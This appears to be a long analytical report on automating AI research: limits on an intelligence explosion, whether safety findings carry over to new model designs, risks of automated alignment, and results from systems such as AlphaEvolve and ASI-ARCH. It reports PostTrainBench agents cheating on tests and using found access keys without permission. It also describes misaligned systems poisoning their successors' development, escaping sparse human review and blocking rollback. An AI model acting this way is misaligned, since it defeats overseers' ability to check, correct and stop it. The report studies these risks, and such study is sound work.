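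The need to coordinate also limits how many researchers can contribute. A million researchers help only if they can avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. New copies of an AI system start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs immediately, and Trammell accepts that this could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Companies could train their models to be more varied. Each copy could also become a better researcher, which would speed up progress without adding more copies.

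The experiments so far are small. In *FormaTheoria* (2026), AI agents translated published mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Agents working in parallel finished one target in 12.3 hours, compared with 51.4 hours in sequence, and used 45.7% more tokens. The time saved was large relative to the extra tokens, but the project could map in advance which results depended on which, and that is seldom possible in open-ended research. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), which is closer to ordinary AI research, three automated laboratories working at the same time reached accuracy milestones sooner than one working alone, but they duplicated some of the work and cost about $280 instead of $92.

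Both experiments are far below the scale at which Trammell expects the limit to matter. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Without such results, nobody knows whether extra researchers stop helping at a thousand or at a hundred million.

### The time between one AI system and the next

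Ord considers the same problem in terms of how long the feedback loop takes. His "generation time" is the time an AI system takes to help build a better system, which can then help build the next. In the usual growth equation, every improvement starts producing further improvements immediately, but a real company has to finish building the better system first.

The length of each round matters most for the claim that progress could head towards infinity by some date. Infinitely many rounds would have to fit in before that date, so they would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total length to stay finite. Rounds of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on fit into one year. Rounds of one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, and their total grows without limit. Ord shows that if rounds have a minimum length, growth cannot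 become infinite by any date, however much each round achieves.

Suppose the first round takes six months, each round doubles the quality of AI software, and each is 10% shorter than the one before. With no minimum length for a round, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. If no round can take less than a month, the rounds stop getting shorter after a little over four years. From then on, software quality doubles every month, which is six times the original rate.

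The loops in AI development differ widely in length. Ord estimates that replacing the current method of making advanced chips takes decades, improving pretraining takes months, and redesigning a scaffold, the software that organises a model's work and gives it tools, takes seconds. The fastest loops change only a small part of the whole system, so he expects them to run out of improvements unless the model itself changes too. Automation could shorten all of these loops, but he thinks each will eventually reach a minimum length.

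He therefore thinks an explosion would most likely have several phases. Progress would begin at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then accelerate as machines shorten the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, progress would continue at a much faster exponential rate before levelling off as AI approaches some limit on its ability.

Ord's argument is compatible with Davidson and Houlden's finding that adding training time to their model barely changed the results, because they asked how often several years of progress would fit into one. That can happen without growth becoming infinite. As Ord points out, if progress became ten times as fast and didn't accelerate further, each year would still bring a decade's worth. He suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. In *Toby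 Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, he judged an intelligence explosion unlikely but credible.

### The tasks that people still do

In Tadepalli's strictest model, the work that only people can do limits the speed of research as a whole. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If people must still do a share h of the original work at their old speed, and AI does the rest s times as fast, then

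overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1−h)/s)

If people still do a tenth of the work, AI that is 100 times as fast makes the whole process 9.2 times as fast. Making the AI another ten times faster raises this only to 9.9. But if people's share falls to a twentieth, AI that is 100 times as fast raises it to 16.8. So the dispute is mostly about whether people's share keeps shrinking.

The share of research tasks done by humans might stop shrinking because some tasks resist automation, possibly including setting up a whole new research programme and work whose success is hard to measure. It could also stop shrinking because new human tasks keep appearing. Researchers who no longer write code might find that progress now depends on a kind of judgement that AI lacks, and once AI acquires that, on another kind.

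The most developed reply is an economic model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which covers AI research, chip development and the rest of the economy. The paper describes two feedback loops. The first links fields of research, as better software helps to design better chips, which can run more automated researchers. The second is economic, as higher output pays for more research and computing power. In the model, growth becomes explosive when the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

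In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about this work, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating only 13% of tasks in every part of the economy would be enough to bring on explosive growth. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to reaching that point as automating one in the production of final goods, because the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly in chip research than elsewhere. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years.

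These figures leave out the bottleneck from remaining human tasks. They come from a version of the model in which abundant AI work can make up for slow human work without limit (ρ = 0 in the formula above). The column acknowledges this and cites the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who call the missing effect "endogenous dampening". As AI labour becomes plentiful, each addition contributes less, because output depends increasingly on tasks only people can do.

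Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, but show that automating more tasks fast enough can offset them, because AI keeps taking over the tasks that limit progress before they slow it too much. The argument works mathematically, and it identifies the rate at which tasks pass from people to AI as the quantity to measure. But it gives a condition for explosive growth without establishing whether that condition will be met. A continuing supply of new human tasks would make it harder to meet.

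In this model, unlike in a software-only explosion, the number of chips can grow, which eases the compute constraint. But the feedback loop then depends partly on chip factories and ordinary investment, which move much more slowly than software. Close to the threshold, growth that counts as explosive in this model could still take many decades to become infinite.

### Why experts draw different conclusions from the same evidence

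In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a meeting on automated AI research with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) write in their report on the meeting, *When AI Builds AI*, that some observers of the field see the first stages of a self-improvement loop, while others see an extension of ordinary software tools, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages or from paper to spreadsheets.

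Most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas. The two groups often misunderstood each other because they imagined automation differently. In one view, each improvement multiplies researchers' productivity and helps automate the remaining work. In another, the multiplier rises for a while and then fades because research yields too little. Some participants thought in terms of Amdahl's law, and others expected new human tasks to keep appearing. Participants still broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments and companies should start preparing for one.

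Toner and colleagues conclude that new evidence may not settle the dispute in advance, because each side can explain results that seem to count against it. In 2025, for example, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could call this a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and expect a quick fix. When AI takes over more tasks, those who expect fast progress see momentum, but sceptics can answer that AI is automating the tasks easiest to describe and check, and that harder ones come next.

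Figures published since then show a jump in the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads. This makes the comparison with spreadsheets hard to defend, since no spreadsheet completes most of a research task from a short request. The jump is much weaker evidence against the view that progress will level off, because choosing what to pursue remains Claude's weak point. Ord finds a similar limit in the mathematics of growth, where measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out growth towards infinity unless researchers already know the form of the growth equation.

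The workshop participants still wanted companies to publish more, and some of the indicators they proposed bear directly on the disagreement. One is how a company splits its experimental compute between experiments designed by people and those designed by AI, which would show how much its leaders trust AI to judge what to test. Another is whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that are hard to automate as AI takes over the old ones.

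## Three views on whether safety findings would carry over to new kinds of model

AI methods could change a lot even without an intelligence explosion. In Forethought's example of a burst of progress that fades, software still improves about thirtyfold in a year, and gains that large would probably require new architectures, optimisers and training methods.

Researchers disagree about whether the safety evidence from today's models would apply to new kinds of model. Some expect it to stop applying, because research will change the features of models that the evidence depends on. Others expect most of it to carry over, because new models will be similar enough to train and test in the same ways. A third group, including Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, expects today's safety methods to stop working at some point but thinks automated researchers can help find new ones in time.

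### Why findings might lapse

The argument that safety findings would not carry over to new kinds of model has three premises. The first is that safety properties depend on particular features of today's models. The second is that companies select research that improves capability, and this research changes those features. The third is that retesting takes so long that companies come to rely on new models before anyone knows which findings still hold.

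A 2018 argument about a "paradigmatic gap" uses the switch from horses to cars to explain how new technology can make safety work obsolete. In the 1890s, New York City had more than 100,000 horses, and their manure was becoming a danger to public health. Sweepers cleared paths through it and carting services took it away, but the problem ended only when cars replaced the horses. Cars brought exhaust fumes and much deadlier drunk driving, which engineers of the horse era could not have foreseen or prevented.

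Safety researchers could go wrong in the same two ways. They may be working on a problem that will disappear with later AI systems, as the manure carters' problem did with the arrival of cars. Or they may be working on a lasting problem but developing solutions that won't carry over. Cars hit pedestrians, as runaway horses did, but today's road safety measures, such as stop lights and airbags, look nothing like those of the horse era. Two safety researchers who discussed the analogy replied that people could have invented brakes, stop lights and seat belts for carriages, and that imagining very fast horses might have led them to the idea of roads without pedestrians.

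The 2018 argument also listed features of machine learning that might disappear within decades, including reinforcement learning, training by small adjustments to a network's weights, and training a system before deploying it. Eight years later, companies still build frontier models this way. But a safety finding can stop applying even while these methods remain in use, since a company could use all three to train a model that reasons without text.

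Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, thinks automated researchers might build a new kind of model to make AI more efficient or capable. People have already trained models to reason in strings of numbers instead of words. Other designs, such as recurrent depth, reuse the same layers to do more computation before producing each word.

Most of Lermen's argument, however, concerns scale and would apply even if models stayed much as they are. He imagines 10,000 automated researchers that each produce about 1,000 tokens a second, or roughly a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading 40 hours a week could read about 100 million words a day, around one part in 10,000 of that output. If the number of automated researchers grows with the world's AI computing capacity, the share that people can read falls to about one part in a million by 2030. Anthropic already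 runs three times as many agents as Lermen imagines, but they spend much of their time waiting for people and so produce far less than his rate implies.

People can find common problems by reading a random sample of tasks. If agents cheat on 1% of tasks, a sample of 10,000 will contain about a hundred cases. But that sample has only about a 1% chance of including something that happens once in a million tasks, and a single act of sabotage could do serious harm.

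Companies would therefore need AI systems to summarise the work and flag suspicious parts. Lermen points out that this requires a trustworthy AI overseer, which alignment research has not yet produced. He also expects people to check less carefully once the first few rounds look fine, as they do with other automated systems.

Lermen adds that automation will speed up capability research more than alignment research, because researchers can use benchmarks to score code and mathematics but have no agreed way to score honesty or willingness to accept correction. If he is right, retesting will fall further behind as automation increases. Today, a company that finds a safety failure can return to an earlier model, retrain or pause. Lermen argues that a strongly superhuman, misaligned system might prevent all three, so late testing could lead to an irreversible failure. That outcome requires much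 more than outdated evidence, since the system must also have harmful aims and the ability to resist its developers.

### Why findings might carry over

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), makes the most developed case that safety findings would carry over to new kinds of model. It chooses methods that a company can quickly apply to the way it already builds AI. It assumes that the current paradigm will continue, meaning that AI will keep improving through more compute and data, through learning and search, and through algorithms that make better use of them.

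Under this definition, a new architecture or optimiser is part of the paradigm. Shah and colleagues give two examples of a real break: systems that hardly learn at all, and computer emulations of human minds. Their assumption is therefore likely to hold, but it gives much stronger reason to expect some safety findings to carry over than others. Developers could still train a network on examples and feedback after replacing the Transformer, so methods for teaching it to refuse harmful requests might well still work. The assumption gives no similar reason to expect the network to keep reasoning in readable text.

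Shah and colleagues expect the current paradigm to last, partly because companies have invested heavily in its hardware and skills, and partly because its continuing success leaves little reason to fund alternatives. Automated researchers would weaken some of these reasons, because a company with millions of them could explore unusual designs without hiring specialists or taking people off other projects. Investment in chips would still favour designs that run well on existing hardware. Shah and colleagues acknowledge, however, that rising costs could make cheaper alternatives more attractive. They write that if another paradigm took over, they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach.

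For safety findings to carry over, the old tests must also still work. Evaluators can give a new model the same hacking tasks or harmful requests without knowing anything about its design, and they can repeat many training experiments, such as rewarding a model for cheating and watching what else changes. But a test that still runs can give misleading results. For example, a questionnaire that identifies flattery in today's language models might not predict how a different sort of network behaves towards its users.

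Some findings have already outlasted large changes in AI. Researchers discovered in 2013 that tiny alterations to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. Similar attacks have worked on later networks despite new architectures and pretraining, and training on examples of the attacks is still the main partial remedy. This is good evidence that researchers can learn lasting facts from early systems, but weaker evidence about safety properties, because what lasted was a flaw and an incomplete remedy.

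Biologists made a similar bet when they studied viruses that infect bacteria, and learned much that also applied to complex organisms. But they already knew a good deal about those organisms and could check which findings applied. Nobody can yet make that check for AI systems far more capable than today's.

The remaining premise is that changes arrive gradually enough for people to test each one. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability will not make large jumps if compute and research effort grow gradually. They can tolerate some surprises if they are not too large, too frequent or spread across too many abilities. Under this assumption, their plan has to cover only the next several increases in scale.

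Shah and colleagues assume this continuity relative to the amount of research, but not relative to calendar time. If automation allows ten years of research to be done in one, models could improve in the same small steps, but testers would have a tenth of the time to examine each. Shah and colleagues respond that AI systems will have to do more of the safety work, and eventually the vast majority of it. The argument that safety findings would carry over during rapid acceleration therefore depends on automating safety research too.

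### Why replacements might arrive in time

The plan to automate safety research became prominent in 2023, when OpenAI set up a team to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article on the news site Transformer, quotes the team's leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, as writing that current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence" because they rely on people's ability to supervise AI.

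Leike, now at Anthropic, still holds that view. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that once people can no longer understand what models do on many tasks, a lot of current approaches "won't work the same way". But he thinks people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves if they can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He argues that if people could eventually have aligned a superintelligence, this model could too.

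This argument holds only if people can check the work of a human-level researcher. Leike thinks they can, because the work is in their own field. It also requires a way to score progress in enough areas of safety research for automated researchers to improve. He cites automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke misbehaviour and another judges the result, and experiments that measure how much of a strong model's ability a weaker supervisor can bring out. Finally, automation has to arrive gradually enough for researchers to improve their safeguards as they go, and Leike says the transition "looks pretty continuous".

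Joe Carlsmith proposes a similar sequence in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Automated researchers would first do a large amount of work that experiments or formal methods can check, which would then help people safely automate the more conceptual parts. He thinks there is "a real shot" at success but also finds failure plausible. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), automated researchers reduced failures that people already knew how to measure, but new failures may have no benchmark.

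Critics doubt that safety research can keep up with capability research. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that companies can ultimately judge capability research by revenue, or by an economy's output of chips and electricity, whereas people have to judge alignment by their own fallible opinion. Capability researchers can also recover from a failure and try again, which might be impossible after a serious alignment failure.

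In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) calls fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms". He argues that if people build an automated alignment researcher and then step aside, building it is their last piece of alignment work, and they have to get it right without knowing what it will face. He accepts help from AI systems, and thinks an automated process would be better than none if companies go ahead anyway, but he would not rely on it for safety.

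Conitzer also thinks people misunderstand one another because they imagine different outcomes. Advanced AI might resemble today's models but be more capable, it might act independently in the physical world while still reasoning in terms people can follow, or it might think in concepts people cannot grasp. In the last case, asking people for feedback would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Leike's plan is meant for this case, but people have to do its checks earlier, while they still understand the work.

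### How errors could compound

If each generation of AI helps to align the next, one mistake can affect many later models. A flawed safety method shapes a model, which then helps to develop and test the method for its successor. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, illustrated the danger with a simple calculation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. If an alignment method is 99.9% accurate in each generation and nobody corrects the errors, then

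accuracy after n generations = 0.999^n

This gives about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. If companies produced a new generation every month, 50 generations would take about four years and 500 would take more than forty.

The formula assumes a constant error rate, but in practice the rate could rise or fall. Shah and colleagues hope that well-aligned systems will align their successors better than people would. If the chance of failure per generation started at 0.1% and halved each time, the total chance of failure would never exceed about 0.2%. If the chance per generation instead rose by a tenth each time, because each model was harder to check than the last, the chance of getting through 50 generations without a failure would be about 30%. The trend in the error rate could therefore matter more than its starting value.

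Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, explain why it might rise. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In the plan they examine, people and a trusted first agent gather evidence that a second agent is safe. The second then helps gather evidence about a third, and so on. Bowkis and colleagues think this process could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment, even if none of the agents tries to deceive anyone.

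Part of the problem is that training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent building a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden aim) might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

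Agents that share weights and training data are also likely to share blind spots. Suppose three checks each miss a dangerous flaw one time in ten. All three miss it one time in a thousand if they fail independently, but one time in ten if they share a blind spot. Leike suggests having models replicate important results many times, but replication by similar models would not remove an error they share. Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, adds in a reply to Leike that agents make small judgements throughout their work, such as which results to plot or report, so reviewers can't check the doubtful parts separately.

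Scientists make systematic mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on this kind of correction, because a company might deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake. So far, companies have learned from some failures, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but this works only while people can detect a failure and still stop the system.

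Deliberate sabotage would make the compounding of errors worse. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors, in which case they would design the errors to escape notice.

### What would count against each view

| View | Premise its supporters reject | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Findings lapse | Existing tests and training methods will still work on new models | Safety results stay accurate through several major changes of design, or retesting keeps up as research accelerates |
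| Findings carry over | Capability research will remove the features that safety methods need | Companies adopt designs that existing monitors cannot read, or old tests stop predicting how models behave in use |
| Findings lapse but can be replaced | Safety research must fall behind capability research | Automation speeds up capability research much more than safety research, or reviewers miss serious errors in automated safety work |

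Researchers would have to check separately whether findings about each safety property carry over. A hacking test might still work on a new architecture that makes chain-of-thought monitoring impossible, so findings about dangerous abilities could carry over even if findings about oversight did not. Good scores on old tests would also be weak evidence that findings carry over, unless those tests still predicted how the new models behaved in ordinary use.

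The most direct test of the replacement view would measure how well reviewers catch errors. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* (2026) proposes giving safety researchers flawed work without telling them which pieces are flawed, and counting how many errors they catch. The paper expresses doubt that the test would work in its current form. Even a better version could include only errors that people know how to create, whereas Bowkis and colleagues worry most about errors that people would not think of.

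## What automated researchers have discovered so far

Automated researchers have found faster training code and better architectures, optimisers and training data. Most of the published gains are small, or come from models much smaller than the ones companies sell. Private results are probably ahead of published ones. For example, an AI system found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, and Google used the method for more than a year before Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported it.

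### How an automated search works

Nearly all of these systems repeat the same steps. A language model proposes a change, usually by writing code. A program tests the change, often by training a small model with it, and scores the result. The system then keeps the best changes, and the language model alters or combines them to make new ones.

AlphaEvolve, the system that improved Google's scheduling, searches for better programs by having Google's Gemini models write variations, which an evaluator runs and scores. The user normally supplies the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). People therefore decide what counts as better, and the search can improve only what a computer can measure.

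Users also write a description of the problem and a simple first solution, and this can be the slow part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months refining their goals while working with AlphaEvolve, because they had to discover constraints they had not thought to write down.

### Training methods

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones. This made that part of Gemini's code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the multiplication took up only about 5% of training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling method that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

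Google measured these gains at full scale. Faster code is also unlikely to fail on a larger model, because it does the same arithmetic as before and has essentially no effect on what the model learns.

Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve also saves labour, because optimising this kind of code now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models. That gain is far larger than the 1% for Gemini, perhaps because Google's engineers had already optimised Gemini's training.

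Post-training, which covers everything between pretraining and release, is a harder test because agents have to change what a model learns. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent one of four small pretrained models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters (or weights), and asked it to raise the model's score on one of seven benchmarks. Each agent had internet access and ten hours on a single chip, but no starter code, training data or advice on method.

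In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a model's coding. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove test questions and started training on about 203,000 examples. The job hit a time limit after nearly six hours, with less than 40% of the training done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file, and then trained again on 30,000. The model's score rose from 0 to 37.3%, and running the agent itself cost $4.62.

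The best agent overall was Claude Opus 4.6. The scores below are averages across the four models.

| Benchmark | Pretrained model | Same model, shown examples in its prompt | After the best agent's training | Developers' own post-trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Coding | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
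| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The agent tripled the average score, but showing untrained models a few examples achieved most of the same improvement. On every benchmark except function calling, the models the agent trained did about as well as these untrained models, or worse. Much of what they learned from the training was probably how to answer in the right format.

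Some agents have beaten a model's own developers on a single benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small models to score 89% on function calling, while Google's own version scored 67%. The comparison favours the agent, because Google was training the model for many uses and the agent was training it for only one.

The scores were also rising quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) averaged 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) averaged 17.1%. The 23.2% score dates from early 2026 and almost certainly understates what agents can do now. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) uses the same benchmark to compare agents built on newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

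Some agents broke the rules by training on test questions, submitting a model that someone else had already post-trained, or using access keys they found to generate synthetic data without permission. Rank and colleagues used another model to check for cheating and gave flagged runs the untrained model's score.

### Architectures

The best-known automated search for architectures is ASI-ARCH, in which a group of Chinese researchers searched for linear attention designs. In a standard Transformer, each token draws on every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation for attention. Linear attention replaces the growing record of earlier tokens with a fixed-size summary, so the computation only doubles, but it is difficult to decide what the summary should keep.

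*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu et al., 2025) describes an automated system that searched for improvements to DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers. One agent proposes a new design and writes its code, a second trains and tests it, and a third analyses the result to inform the next round. The system ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. The researchers retrained about 150 of them at 340 million parameters, where 105 achieved what the paper calls state-of-the-art results. They then trained the top five at 1.3 billion parameters.

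The first version of the paper, in July 2025, counted 106 designs and called the system a demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research. Critics thought the designs performed similarly and that some might have won by chance. They also objected that a third of each design's score comes from another language model's opinion of it, which could reward a persuasive description.

In the revised paper, the best design at 1.3 billion parameters averaged 52.0% across 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. One of the five finalists did worse than Mamba2. The best design led DeltaNet by 1.5 points on the eight benchmarks that had guided the search, but by only 0.25 on six new ones. Picking the top scorers from a large group tends to produce this pattern, because some of them scored well by luck. But Mamba2's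 lead over DeltaNet disappeared on the new benchmarks, so those benchmarks may be bad at separating these models.

The finalists also trained 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used roughly 40–100% more memory. In the time the slowest finalist took to process its 15 billion tokens, DeltaNet could have processed about 22 billion. With equal training time, the one-point lead might have shrunk or disappeared.

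People played a large part in the search. They chose the problem, the starting design, the benchmarks and the scoring formula, and they condensed about 100 papers into notes for the agents. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the source of each design idea. It traced 52% to the human literature and 38% to the system's own experiments, and labelled 10% as original. Among the 105 successful designs, the original share was 7%. People's role may shrink, since notes compiled by GPT-5.5 later worked about as well as those compiled by people.

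Linear attention also suits this kind of search. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that human designers have usually changed one or two choices at a time, which leaves many combinations untried. ASI-ARCH's best designs mostly combine familiar parts, especially gates that control how much information passes along each path. Combining parts this way still goes beyond adjusting numerical settings in a fixed design, where agents would add little to older automatic tools, as *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) notes. Some of the lessons also improved three other families of model, by 0.14 to 2.05 points.

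All frontier models still used the Transformer in June 2026, almost a year after ASI-ARCH appeared.

Newer systems intervene before training finishes. In doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), while a small network trains, an agent reads its internal state, works out what the network is failing to learn, and changes its data, training objective, update rule or architecture.

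### Optimisers

OPTScientist uses four agents to search for optimisers: one suggests a hypothesis, one turns it into candidate rules, one tests them and one reviews the results. The agents write in a small special-purpose language instead of ordinary code, so a program can reject invalid rules before a training run starts. If the search gets stuck, the agents can add simple new operations to the language.

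The best discovery reported in *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is an optimiser that builds on Muon, a strong optimiser designed by people. On a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 3.15 billion tokens, the new optimiser's final loss was 0.57% lower than Muon's, and its loss was lower at every check during training. It needed only 0.4% more memory than Muon for the values it stores between training steps.

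Li and colleagues designed the language, the starting examples and the tests. The new rule updates only some of the network's weights, and an older optimiser updates the rest. The researchers say they need to test the rule on larger models, in longer runs and on other architectures before they can claim a general advantage.

One optimiser's small lead over another is also easy to misread, because different optimisers work best with different settings. Researchers long believed SGD, a simple optimiser, was much worse than the popular Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found that the right settings nearly closed the gap.

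In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite the optimiser's code during training. The agent can respond when the loss suddenly jumps, or treat one part of the network differently from another. On image and language tasks for which nobody had tuned a recipe, it matched or beat the best standard recipe. Companies tune the recipes for their main models carefully, so the result may matter more for unusual designs. Bai and colleagues point out that when a new architecture trains badly, researchers often can't tell whether the architecture is worse or just needs a different optimiser. An agent that supplied a suitable optimiser for each design could keep a search like ASI-ARCH from discarding good ones.

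### Synthetic data and training environments

The same loop can improve training data. An agent collects or writes examples, trains a model on them, checks what the model still gets wrong, and writes more examples to address those errors. ANDES works roughly this way. Another system, DataMaster, explores many ways of finding and preparing data and records what it learns from each. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that both raised scores on PostTrainBench, so the evidence for them comes from models of at most 4 billion parameters.

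RSI-Dojo produces training environments, which are tasks that a model can attempt and a program can score. Each task asks an agent to post-train another model. Researchers can then train a model on records of the agents' attempts to make it better at post-training. This is a small version of the feedback loop in the forecasts, because the research produces a better automated researcher.

*ASI-Evolve* (2026) applies one search system to architectures, training data and training algorithms. Google DeepMind also lists synthetic data among AlphaEvolve's uses but gives no figures. There is less public evidence at large scale here than for faster code, even though companies already rely heavily on synthetic data.

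### Whole papers, and choosing which ideas to test

In March 2026, *Nature* published a description of The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and university researchers that tries to automate the entire research process. It generates ideas, writes code, runs experiments, plots the results, writes a paper and reviews it. According to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), one of the system's papers passed peer review at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

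The team had submitted three papers, and only one met the workshop's standard. None of the three would have qualified for the main conference, which has a higher standard. According to The Point's *AI scientists are changing research institutions!* (2026), a reprint of a *Nature* editorial, the accepted paper found that a particular technique failed to improve how neural networks learn. Negative results can save other researchers an experiment. But the paper is evidence that AI can complete the research process, and little evidence about whether it can find something important.

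Davidson's suggestion that automated researchers could save compute by choosing experiments better depends on whether they can predict which ideas will work.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a model could read descriptions of two ideas from published papers and predict which had done better on a set of benchmarks. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, GPT-4.1 combined with a tool for finding related papers was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Without that training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did no better than chance.

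The system also beat human experts at picking the better idea in 45 pairs about language models, getting 29 right against 22 for the majority vote of five experts. However, the best expert on each topic would have got 27, and with so few pairs, a lead of two is very weak evidence that the system is better. On unpublished ideas, which better resemble real use, the system's accuracy was 63.6%. A team that could test only one idea from each pair would therefore pick the better one about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 by guessing. This is useful, but researchers would still need to run most of their experiments.

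Models predict better when they can learn from earlier experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) drew on more than 2,600 experiments totalling over 171,000 chip-hours. When agents could run only a fixed number of new experiments, lessons from earlier ones on the same problem raised the best gain they found by 15.8%, and lessons from other problems raised it by 11.6%. Adding these lessons could help more than switching models or giving the model more time to reason.

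This partly supports Davidson, since labour can get more out of each experiment. But predictors that learn from past results depend on experiments that researchers have already run. They may also be least reliable on ideas unlike any that researchers have tried, and the largest advances may be among those ideas.

### Where past gains came from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that a few large changes mattered much more to AI progress than small discoveries did. A workforce that produces small discoveries in bulk might therefore not be enough to continue the trend.

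*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of these gains, researchers later trained small models with and without well-known improvements from that period. Together, the improvements they tested made training only about eight times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted almost 22 times, so the improvements overlapped considerably.

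Most of the missing gain appeared only with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues describe an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, f. If the old method needs compute C to reach some loss, the new one needs C/f. For some changes, f is the same at every scale. For others it grows, because the new method's loss falls faster as compute increases. If the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks in proportion to C^(−a) under the old method and C^(−b) under the new one, with b larger than a, then

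f(C) = constant × C^(1 − a/b)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a/b is 0.75. Every 10,000-fold increase in compute then multiplies f by 10. A new architecture that needed twice as much compute as the old one in a small test would need only a fifth as much in a run 10,000 times larger, but anyone who saw only the small test would reject it.

Two changes of this kind account for most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. One is the move to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time. In their small experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8 times to 29 times as the target loss fell. They estimate an advantage of about 350 times at 2023 levels of compute.

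The other is a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Researchers adopted it in 2022, and it gave another 3.7-fold gain by 2023. The rule it replaced was wrong partly because its inventors had worked it out on small models.

Gundlach and colleagues can explain a total gain of about 3,360 times. The two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, which lets gains that multiply be added together.

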